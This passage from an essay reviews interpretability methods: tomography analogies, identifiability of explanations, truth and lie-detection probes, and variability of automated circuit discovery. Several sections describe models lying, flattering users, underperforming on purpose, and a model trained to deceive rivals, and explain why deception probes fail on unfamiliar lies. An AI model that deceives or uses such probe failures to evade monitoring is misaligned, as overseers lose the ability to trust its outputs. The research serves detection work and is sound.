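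The output of a ReLU network can grow without limit, so its Fourier integral may not converge, as Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) note in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*. They instead define the transform indirectly, through its effect on smooth functions that decay rapidly. Multiplying f by a very wide bell curve also solves the problem and thickens the lines only slightly.

*Neural Network with Unbounded Activation Functions is Universal Approximator* (2015) traces the connection between neural networks and tomography to early work by Carroll and Dickinson and by Ito, who treated a network as a Radon transform, the operation that turns an object into its projections. They studied which functions networks can approximate, not what a limited set of tests reveals about a network.

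A closer precedent comes from research on masking, in which researchers hide parts of a prompt to find out which parts matter. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, and miss that the words are positive only as a pair. A masking pattern is a string of zeros and ones, and the model's output as a function of that string has its own Fourier transform, with one coefficient F(k) for each set of words k. If the researcher uses only the patterns in a linear subspace, described by a matrix M, the measured coefficients are

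U(j) = Σ F(k), summed over all k with Mk = j

If the researcher always hides "never" and "fails" together, the coefficients for the two single words combine into one sum, and the coefficient for the pair is added to the constant term. The same thing happened with the three units, where two effects merged and a third could not be detected.

Kang and colleagues designed their tests to undo the merging. They use three randomly chosen subspaces, so coefficients that merge in one often separate in another. They also shift each subspace by several fixed patterns. A shift reverses the sign of some coefficients, and the sequence of reversals identifies which set of words produced the effect. If only a few sets matter and most are small, the method can handle about 1,000 words using tens of thousands of masked prompts, instead of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns. Shifting also works on the three-unit network. If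 the researcher fixes x₃ at 1 instead of 0, the graph of the output against x₁ has two bends, at −1 and 1, which shows there are two units.

### A cloud of activations

For activation directions, the central slice theorem applies without reversal. Running a model on many prompts and recording one activation h for each gives a cloud of points. To test a direction φ, a researcher computes φ·h for every point and looks at the distribution of the results. That distribution is a projection of the cloud, because it counts together all points that differ only in directions perpendicular to φ. Each tested direction therefore gives one line through the centre of the cloud's Fourier transform.

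The corresponding uniqueness result in statistics is the Cramér–Wold theorem, by which a distribution's projections in all directions determine the distribution. In *Support theorems for the Radon transform and Cramér-Wold theorems*, Boman and Lindskog (2008) describe such theorems as equivalent to theorems that different objects have different Radon transforms.

Testing a few directions is not always enough to tell two clouds of points apart. One cloud might have half its points at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while another has half at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1). Along either axis, both clouds have half their points at 1 and half at −1. Testing along a diagonal separates them, just as a third view separated the two particles with nearly identical projections.

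In principle, projections along a narrow but continuous range of directions are enough to identify a distribution. *Weak Convergence from Projections Along a Positive-Measure Set of Directions* (Cholaquidis and Hernández-Banadik, 2026) proves this for directions that cover any positive area of the sphere, however small, provided that each projection has finite moments (the averages of its powers) and is determined by them. The average of (φ·h)ᵐ is a polynomial in φ. If two distributions have the same projections in the tested directions, the difference between their polynomials is zero there. A polynomial of this kind that is zero on a positive area is zero everywhere, so the two distributions have the same moments in every direction.

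Cholaquidis and Hernández-Banadik mention limited-angle tomography as a setting for their theorem, which resembles the uniqueness result that Salo states for objects of finite size. Their theorem has a similar practical weakness, because it gives no method for reconstructing the cloud from a finite sample. A real experiment also tests only a finite number of directions, which cover no area.

A prior, an assumption about the object made before measuring, can make up for missing directions. *A Cramér-Wold theorem for mixtures* (2024) shows that a mixture of m Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds in d dimensions is determined by a suitable set of (2m − 1)(d² + d − 2)/2 + 1 directions. For a single Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, a common size for activations, that is about 8.4 million directions, so even a strong prior leaves a lot to measure. *LeJEPA* (2025), which introduces a training method that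 tests a network's activations along a limited number of directions, assumes only that the density of the cloud is smooth. When the tested directions match the target distribution perfectly, it bounds the average error in random directions by an amount that depends on how smooth the density is.

The comparison with a microscope is exact only while the prompts stay fixed, because changing the prompts changes the cloud of activations, whereas tilting a specimen doesn't change the specimen. If all the prompts are affirmative, the cloud contains no information about negated sentences, and testing more directions won't add any. Researchers also usually look for a single concept direction instead of reconstructing the whole cloud, so they wouldn't normally end up with a stretched cloud.

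### Outputs that hide a difference

The three-unit network also shows how observing too few outputs can mislead a researcher. Its output is the sum of its units' activations, a₁ + a₂ + a₃, so adding 1 to a₁ and subtracting 1 from a₂ leaves the output unchanged. If the network had a second output equal to a₁ − a₂, the same change would raise that output by 2. A researcher who recorded only the sum might conclude that the direction (1, −1, 0) plays no part in the computation.

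For a small change v to an activation, the observed outputs change by approximately Jv, where the Jacobian matrix J contains the sensitivity of each output to each activation entry. The change is invisible to first order when Jv = 0, the same kind of equation as in tomography. With one observed number and 4,096 activation entries, at least 4,095 independent directions are invisible to first order on any single prompt. But J differs between prompts, so running more prompts can reveal some of these directions. Steering and patching measure effects on chosen outputs, so they have this null space too.

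### Queries, explanations and fit

A single experiment can restrict prompts, directions and outputs at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised), a position paper, proposes a framework that covers all three. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the pictures, because it didn't correct for the number of places tested.

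The paper treats an explanation as a simpler model that should answer questions about the network. An interpretability task then has three parts. One is a distribution μ over queries, such as what the network would output if a researcher set a certain activation to zero. Another is a class E of allowed explanations, such as linear probes or circuits. The last is a measure of fit, D, which gives the distance between the network's answer and the explanation's. The error of an explanation e is the average distance:

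L(e) = average of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q), for queries q drawn from μ

A task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in E has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. If several tie for the lowest error, the paper recommends reporting all of them instead of choosing one. In tomography, the queries would be the beams at each tilt angle, and the allowed explanations would be the densities consistent with the prior.

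The paper distinguishes two reasons why an explanation might not be unique. Underspecification means that many models fit the same data equally well, which mainly affects probes, sparse autoencoders and other predictive methods. To address it, the paper proposes allowing fewer explanations, for example by limiting a probe's complexity, which amounts to a stronger prior. Overdetermination means that several mechanisms in the network are each sufficient for the behaviour, which mainly affects circuit discovery and other causal methods. For this, the paper proposes more varied queries, especially targeted interventions, which amounts to widening coverage (the range of conditions that the measurements sample).

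A small example shows why preferring simpler circuits may not resolve overdetermination. An input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B both copy it, and the output Y is 1 if either node is 1. Switching off B leaves Y equal to X, so a circuit containing only A explains the behaviour perfectly. So does a circuit containing only B, or one containing both. The two single-node circuits are equally small, and because A and B are interchangeable, no preference that treats them alike can choose between them. Setting the nodes directly distinguishes the three circuits. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, Y becomes 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves only the full circuit.

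The causes do not pair strictly with the remedies. Tests with x₃ = 0 leave the three-unit network underspecified. A preference for the fewest units selects a unique answer, 2 ReLU(x₁), but that answer is wrong, and only a test with a nonzero x₃ would expose the mistake. A stronger prior can therefore make an explanation unique without making it correct. The paper accounts for this by calling for such restrictions to be reported as assumptions rather than findings. It also shows that if some allowed explanation answers every query exactly, adding queries can only shrink the set of perfect explanations.

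### Where networks differ from specimens

Microscopists usually cannot record the missing angles, but an interpretability researcher with access to the weights can run any input and set any activation to any value, and running a prompt does not damage the model. The researcher could just read the weights of the three-unit network. A large model has billions of weights, and knowing their values does not explain the model. Testing every input is impossible because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts.

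The main obstacle is therefore knowing which tests to run. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compare this to telling apart two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Similarly, they note that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, no analysis of that data can separate them without further assumptions. But someone who suspects that two concepts have merged can often write prompts in which only one changes.

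Full access also makes controls easy to run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes did much better than random guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Their success was therefore not evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment, much as the streaks in the chalk scan were not evidence about the chalk.

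The errors are harder to predict in a network. Projection is linear, so a microscopist can calculate one point-spread function from the tilt range and apply it everywhere. A ReLU network has no such fixed pattern because it is not linear. As Rahaman and colleagues explain, it divides its input space into regions and applies a different linear map in each, depending on which units are active. A finding from one region may not hold in another. In the table of test inputs, the one-unit description is wrong by 0, 0.5, 2 or 5. Nobody could have calculated those errors from the list of tests, which shows which errors are possible but not which one has occurred.

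Finally, a specimen has one true density, while a network may have no single correct explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that the right kind of explanation depends on its purpose, but that the best answer is objective once the researcher has fixed the queries, the allowed explanations and the measure of fit. Researchers who believe that a network implements one particular algorithm need evidence that singles it out. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of about half could suggest more than the evidence supported. Some papers described a circuit that was sufficient for a behaviour as "the" circuit. Joshi and colleagues attribute this to the field's unsettled terminology rather than to unreliable findings.

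## Do narrow prompt sets distort the directions found for a concept?

A direction estimated from a narrow set of prompts can blend the target concept with other features. It then works on similar prompts but may fail, or even give reversed answers, on different ones.

### One neuron, several meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about narrow prompt sets in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They tried to interpret BERT's neurons (single entries of the activation vector) from the sentences that activated each one most. They used about 625,000 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels.

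Among the Quora questions, neuron 221 in the final layer was most active on those about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, its top sentences described events and began with a date. In the novels, its top sentences described people pulling out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who used only one collection would have found a clear, plausible interpretation.

To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which collection each set came from, but not whether it held the top sentences for some direction or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, and 14% of the random samples. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Since random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did, a clear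 pattern is weak evidence that a neuron has a special role.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concept directions, along which a concept becomes more common from any starting point in activation space, from dataset-level directions, where this holds only in the region occupied by one collection of sentences. They used word frequencies as a stand-in for concepts and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% did so in all four. If the collections were unrelated, multiplying their rates would give about 0.5%, so some global directions probably exist, although most trends did not hold across all the collections.

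Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes. Each collection covers its own region of activation space. Similar sentences cluster together, so the top ten sentences for almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

### How two directions blend

In the BERT study, the neuron stayed the same and only its interpretation changed. With a probe, the choice of prompts changes the direction itself. To see how, suppose the activation for a statement is

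h = t(g + ps)

where t is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g represents truth in general. The vector s points from false to true in affirmative statements, but from true to false in negated ones.

| Statement | t | p | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | g + s |
| Paris is in Spain | −1 | 1 | −g − s |
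| Paris is not in Spain | 1 | −1 | g − s |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | −g + s |

In these examples, s is positive whenever the city really is in the country named, even if the sentence contains "not". It might therefore represent only that the two names belong together.

A researcher who uses affirmative statements alone sees only the first two rows. Subtracting the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones gives 2(g + s), so the probe's direction is g + s. Let g and s be perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 1.2. A true affirmative statement then scores 1 + 1.44 = 2.44, and a false one −2.44. But a true negated statement scores

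(g − s)·(g + s) = 1 − 1.44 = −0.44

and a false one scores 0.44. The probe gets every affirmative statement right and every negated statement wrong. As in the three-unit network, two effects have merged because the tests held one variable fixed.

With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the s terms cancel and the probe recovers g. More generally, if half the statements of each kind are true and the average value of p is m, the direction is g + ms. A true negated statement then scores 1 − 1.44m, which is positive when m is below 0.69. In this example, having about 15% negated statements is enough to correct the sign, although the direction still mixes g and s.

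The example puts g and s at right angles only for simplicity. At any angle, (g − s)·(g + s) equals the squared length of g minus the squared length of s. The affirmative probe therefore reverses on negated statements whenever s is longer than g.

### The blend in a language model

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, fitted almost the same formula to activations from the model LLaMA3-8B, adding a term for the average activation of each set of statements. The statements covered six topics, such as the locations of cities and the home countries of inventors, and each affirmative statement had a negated counterpart. They estimated g and s from five topics and tested them on the sixth. The g direction classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately. The s direction was accurate on affirmative statements but almost always wrong on negated ones.

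A direction they trained on affirmative statements alone combined the two. True and false negated statements overlapped along it instead of changing places, as the formula predicts if g and s have similar lengths.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) provides a better check because it follows both directions through all 32 layers of a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. It reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means the probe ranks every true statement above every false one, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed.

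At layer 7, the s direction accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and g for about 10%. In this case, the formula predicts that probes trained on affirmative statements will reverse on negated ones, and they did, with an AUROC near 0 from layers 4 to 10. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction accounted for about 33%. In deeper layers, g dominated, and affirmative probes worked well on negated statements. The probes were nearly perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards, so testing them only on those statements would not have revealed the reversal.

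Including negated statements does not guarantee a pure truth direction. After removing both g and s from the activations, Bürger and colleagues could still separate true from false statements about cities, which suggests that some features track truth only within one topic. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal* on the Alignment Forum, a reader asked whether g might combine several features, some of which might reverse on French text, for example. The reply was that this is possible, because nobody can test every change in the prompts. In the formula, such a feature would add a term qr inside the brackets, with q = 1 for English and −1 for French. English prompts with balanced negation would then yield g + r.

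Some evidence suggests that g is fairly general. Bürger and colleagues used it to build a classifier, trained only on simple affirmative and negated statements, and tested the classifier on replies that the model wrote in role-play scenarios, such as selling a house with termites. It identified 95% of clear lies and truthful replies correctly, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression.

### Labels that never disagree

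Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so the labels can't show which one a probe trained on ally prompts is reading. With rivals, the two are always opposite.

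Jayabahu used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired behaviour, to train Gemma-2-9B to play this game. The trained model lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally prompts had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts, while one trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000. A score so far below 0.5 means that the activations still separate the two values of the bit, with the order reversed, so the 0.006 alone doesn't show that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

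The comparison is imperfect because the probe trained on both kinds of prompt had about twice as many examples and might simply read a copy of the bit from the prompt. The reversal also didn't occur in two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was. Their ally probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rival prompts.

In Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu trained one probe on ally prompts with a standard system prompt and another on ally prompts with a variant of it. Both scored perfectly on held-out ally prompts with the variant wording, but on the same rival prompts the first scored 0.986 and the second 0.080. Both probes are therefore consistent with the ally prompts.

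### Truth in very different domains

Negation is a small change compared with the difference between stating a fact and flattering a user. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether truth directions carry over between such domains. They assembled five types of statements: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Each type had about 1,200 examples, except the ethical statements, which numbered 4,000.

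They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model questions about science, mathematics and related subjects, then repeated each question with an answer from a fictional expert. They paired cases where the model switched to the expert's answer with cases where the expert agreed with the model's original answer. For expectation-inverted lying, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then goes against what the user expects, so Ying and colleagues counted it as a lie. Three existing tests covered insider trading, deliberate underperformance and lying in role-play.

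The main experiments used layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. Probes scored above 0.95 on new examples from their own domain. Probes trained on any of the five statement types also worked well on the other four and on some of the existing tests, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five statement types.

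The expectation-inverted results are hard to interpret because the labels change meaning. A probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0 on this dataset, and one that tracked honesty as the dataset defines it would score 1. The observed 0.55 fits neither. The 0.28 could mean that the probe had learned something about literal truth, which this dataset labels in reverse. The labels for sycophantic lying do not change meaning, so those results are better evidence that factual prompts miss a direction.

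Later training may have widened the gap. Probes trained on the four non-ethical types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-3.3-70B and 0.62 in the chat version, which developers had trained further to act as an assistant. In two Qwen models, the corresponding drop appeared only when Ying and colleagues penalised large probe weights more strongly, so the size of the effect depends partly on how one fits the probe.

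### What joint training shows

Ying and colleagues then trained a single probe on all the domains together, and it did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain often fails to find it. In their view, the model has truth directions at every level of generality, from universal to domain-specific.

A probe trained jointly on two domains can work in both even if they have no truth direction in common. Suppose the activations are ta in one domain and tb in the other, where t represents whether a statement is true and a and b are perpendicular. A probe trained only on the first domain gives every statement in the second a score of 0. The joint probe a + b separates true from false perfectly in both, but it fails completely in a third domain with activations tc, where c is perpendicular to both a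 and b.

This example is equivalent to the negation example. If g and s are perpendicular and equally long, then g + s and g − s are also perpendicular, and their sum is 2g. With only two kinds of statement, a general direction plus one that reverses describes the same activations as two separate directions. A third kind can help decide between these descriptions. Bürger and colleagues found that numerical comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two", separated along g but not s, which favours the description with a general direction.

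The domains in Ying's experiments share something, since probes transferred well among the five types of statement. Ying and colleagues also removed the joint direction from the activations, trained again, and repeated this until they had five perpendicular directions that all worked across the domains. But each of these could still be a sum of narrower directions. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility because, in a steering test on Llama-3.1-8B, domain-specific directions raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07.

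The joint probe was tested on new examples from domains it had trained on, so its success doesn't show that it would work on an unseen kind of lie. Ying and colleagues warn that new kinds of deception may evade even broadly trained probes. The natural way to test this is to train on every dataset except one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each dataset, as *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does for classifiers of malicious prompts.

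Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, ran such a test on correct and incorrect answers to questions. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average scores between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Training on several datasets raised scores on a held-out dataset to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five instruction-tuned models, but made little difference in three older GPT-2 models, which scored 0.50 to 0.56. So training on several datasets can help on unseen ones, at least in some models.

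However, Cho and colleagues left a fifth dataset, HaluEval, out of these averages because its format differs most from TruthfulQA's. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Excluding it is reasonable for comparing similar datasets, but someone who wants to catch an unfamiliar kind of lie needs to know how a probe performs on data unlike its training set.

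### Measuring how alike two directions are

The usual measure of similarity between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them. Ying and colleagues found that this cosine predicted only moderately well how a probe would perform in another domain. A version weighted by covariance did much better:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

Here a is the direction of the probe being tested, b is the direction of a probe trained on the target domain, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the target domain's activations, which describes how much they vary in each direction. Across pairs of domains, the weighted similarity explained 98% of the variation in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

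The weighting matters because an activation in this model has 8,192 entries but varies mostly along a small number of directions. Ying and colleagues put the effective dimension of their data below 100. Two probes could have identical weights on the 100 directions that vary and unrelated weights of similar size on the other 8,092. Their ordinary cosine would be around 100/8,192, or 0.012, yet they would give almost the same scores to every statement. The other directions resemble the near-null space in tomography because the training prompts barely constrain the probes' weights on them. New prompts whose activations varied along those directions could make the two probes disagree.

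This may also explain why some scores in the HaluEval result were far below 0.5. The TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions were nearly perpendicular, with an ordinary cosine of 0.08 in absolute value, which would suggest scores near 0.5. But two directions can have an ordinary cosine near zero and still be strongly opposed along the few directions in which the data varies.

The near-perfect prediction is less surprising given that the weighted similarity is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. The target domain's own probe separates true from false almost perfectly, so its scores nearly match the labels, and any probe whose scores correlate with those scores will usually have a high AUROC too. The measure helps explain why a probe succeeded or failed, but it can't be used to predict failures in a new domain before labelling data, because it requires a probe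 already trained on labelled examples from that domain.

### Instructions, difficulty and templates

The wording around a statement can matter as much as its content. Poulis and colleagues compared plain statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" and followed by "Answer:". For simple facts about cities, the truth directions with and without this instruction were almost perpendicular. At some layers, probes trained on plain statements did much worse when the instruction was present. A control that changed the final punctuation mark gave similar results. However, probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to simple facts with the instruction than without it.

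Probes also transferred poorly from an easier task to a harder one. The easier task was to judge claims that exactly two of two listed cities were in a given country, and the harder one used lists of five cities. At layer 25, a probe trained on the easier task scored 0.57 on the harder one, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the harder task. Poulis and colleagues suggest that the model solves the easier task by checking both cities directly, without counting. They acknowledge that they can't rule out an effect of length, because the harder statements are also longer.

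Prompts that ask a model to lie create a similar problem. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes with 57 pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. Most of the first 23 pairs targeted particular kinds of deception, such as exaggeration or concealment. The other 34 varied how the instructions framed honesty, for example as part of the model's identity or role. According to Jayabahu, the choice of pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC across about 2,000 probes tested on the same data.

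Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, shows how a shared template can make a probe look more general than it is. Nyoma trained probes to tell lies from honest answers in a small Qwen model, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. Probes trained on one subject scored 1.000 on each of the other two. But every lie came from the same role-play template, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question. Nyoma points out that the probes may have learned to recognise the template.

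Nyoma then trained probes on role-play lies and tested them on lies from a bluffing game, and vice versa. The average AUROC was 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 when the family changed as well, so the original template can't fully explain the probes' performance. Prompt length may explain part of the rest. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the length of the lies, some probes still transferred between families, but the score for the transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost 0. The padding had an unusually strong effect on Phi-3, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

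A control by Jayabahu shows how misleading such scores can be. The probes were applied to replies that stated no answer, so none could be a lie. The probes still distinguished replies given under honest instructions from those given under deceptive ones.

### Elongation, invisibility or confounding?

The negation and template errors are both ordinary confounding, in which two properties agree throughout the training prompts and the probe can't separate them. They are unlike elongation, where a microscope stretches features because some waves are missing from the reconstruction, because a blended probe contains an unwanted extra component.

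The rule for the blend, g + ms, depends only on the mix of prompts, just as the point-spread function that describes elongation depends only on the tilt angles. But a researcher can apply the rule only after realising that negation matters, and the effect of negation varies even within one network. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same affirmative prompts produced reversed probes in early layers and accurate ones in later layers.

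Sycophantic lying looks more like an invisible surface. If factual statements don't activate the direction that separates sycophantic from honest answers, training a probe on them would not lead it to weight that direction. The probe would then score near 0.5 on sycophantic lies, even though a probe trained on those lies works well. But a blend of two equally strong features also gives a score near 0.5, so the score alone doesn't identify the cause.

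| Possible cause | Narrow probe's AUROC on new prompts | Test that would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Blend with a feature that reverses | Below 0.5 if that feature is stronger than the concept, near 0.5 if they are equal | Retrain with a growing share of new prompts; a reversed score should pass through 0.5 before it becomes accurate |
| Missing direction | Near 0.5 | Train on both kinds of prompt and test on a third; a sum of separate directions should fail there |
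| Shared template | High until the template no longer matches the label | Use the same template for lies and honest answers |
| Labels that change meaning | Below 0.5 | Score the same probe against literal truth and against honesty |

All of these tests require labelled examples of the new kind of prompt. Jayabahu points out that someone monitoring a model that nobody has yet caught lying may not have any.

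## Do restricted inputs create false differences between circuits?

When researchers search for a circuit using different inputs, they often find different connections, even when the model seems to process those inputs in the same way. Most of this difference also appears between two samples of the same kind of input, so gaps in the inputs explain only a small part of the difference.

### How a search removes connections

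Researchers originally found circuits by hand, through long series of patching experiments. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. The algorithm represents a language model as a graph of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Connections in the graph carry the output of one component to another.

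The researcher supplies prompts that elicit a behaviour and corrupted prompts that don't. For example, the older language model GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The corrupted prompts are sentences that favour no particular two-digit ending. ACDC then works as follows:

1. Start with every connection in place, and visit the components in order from the output back to the input.
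2. At each component, take one incoming connection and replace what it carries with what it carried on the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how far the predictions are now from those of the intact model, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.
4. If the replacement increased the average divergence by less than a threshold τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it, and go on to the next.

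On the year task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and earlier manual work had identified all 68.

Each test depends on what the search has already removed. Suppose connections A and B carry the same information, τ is 0.010, and the search tests A first. On common words, removing A raises the divergence by 0.009, so the search removes it. B is then the only route left, so the search keeps it. On rare words, removing A raises the divergence by 0.011, so the search keeps A. With A in place, removing B raises the divergence by 0.009, so the search removes B. The two circuits have no connection in common, although the model uses both connections for both kinds of word. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order of testing changed their results.

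### Common words and rare words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used a copying task to test whether such differences are meaningful. Each prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again, after which the model should produce the target. The corrupted version replaces the repeated words with random ones, so nothing indicates what comes next.

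They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the models' training text. Each band contained 703 lowercase words, with word lengths matched across bands. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on five models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran it three times per condition on each model, drawing new words each time, which gave 75 circuits. The four larger models answered at least 92.9% of prompts correctly in every band, so rare words made the task only slightly harder for them. The smallest model's accuracy ranged from 30% on the rarest words to 67% on the most common.

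Comparing only the circuits' connections might have suggested that large models have separate mechanisms for rare and common words. In the four larger models, rare-word circuits contained more connections than common-word circuits. Circuits from the same band also overlapped slightly but reliably more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, only 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in all five conditions, compared with 74% in the smallest.

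### Testing circuits on other bands

Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialisation, because the circuits worked almost as well on other bands as on their own. In the four larger models, circuits averaged 88% to 96% accuracy on their own bands and 86% to 95% on the others.

They also tested the connections that appeared in only one condition by adding them to the connections shared by all five. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band where the search had found them and by 73.3 points on the other bands. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by 1 point. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the original band.

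Connections shared by all five conditions recovered only 14% to 71% of a full circuit's accuracy. Those found in at least three of the five recovered at least 99% in every model above 70 million parameters. The looser definition works better because a strict intersection excludes redundant routes. In the example with A and B, both circuits work but share no connections.

A small but statistically significant advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained on the original band in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the way they disabled connections, since it disappeared when they used zeros instead of activations from corrupted prompts. This is weak evidence, because zeros left the three largest models with almost no accuracy. When they used average activations, the advantage was about 7 points in two models, though not statistically significant. Slight specialisation therefore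 remains possible. The transfer test could also have missed it, because an advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Another test, the interchange intervention, patched activations between bands. The researchers replaced the activation at the last position with one from another band's prompt and checked whether the model then produced that prompt's target. In the four larger models it did so at least 94% of the time, and swaps between bands worked at least as well as swaps within a band. But these figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was late in every model, where the activation may already contain the answer. The result shows that the models encode the answer similarly for all bands, but they could still have computed it differently.

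The circuits show which components are connected, but not at which token positions the model uses a connection or which features inside a component matter. Two bands could differ in either respect and still have the same circuit.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main tests on subject–verb agreement, using another 75 circuits. The benefit of band-specific connections again carried over to other bands, at 94% to 99%. Only one model showed a significant advantage (1.9 points) on the original band.

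### Would these tests detect real specialisation?

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the query, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling attention heads impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling MLP blocks did the reverse.

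The same search and transfer tests separated the two rules in all six models. The researchers measured overlap by the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.79 for circuits found with the same rule and 0.21 for circuits found with different rules. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect a complete separation in a small model, but they might miss a partial one in a large pretrained model.

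Loose evaluation also hides differences between circuits. Many studies keep all of a component's outgoing connections if the circuit includes at least one of them, which restores many of the connections that the search removed. In the smallest Pythia model, this looser test raised the accuracy of the connections shared by all five conditions by 22 percentage points. In the largest, it raised accuracy by 85 points, from about 12% for those connections alone to about 97%.

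### Many explanations with no inputs missing

Testing every possible input doesn't guarantee a unique circuit either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Their tests covered all four possible input pairs, with some added noise.

They then tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each circuit, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its units as logic gates consistent with their activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. This produced 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

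These counts may overstate the number of distinct mechanisms, since adding a harmless connection to a working circuit gives another working circuit. Still, when Méloux and colleagues widened each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several logic gates reduced the number, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

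*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this lack of a unique explanation from estimation error, such as variation between samples. More inputs of the same kind can reduce estimation error but would not single out one explanation of the XOR network.

### Analysts' choices

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would reach the same conclusion about one model, GPT-2 Small. The task was to finish sentences in which, for example, John and Mary go out and Mary gives something to John. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to score connections, how to disable them, how to corrupt the prompts and how to measure success. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the size rule.

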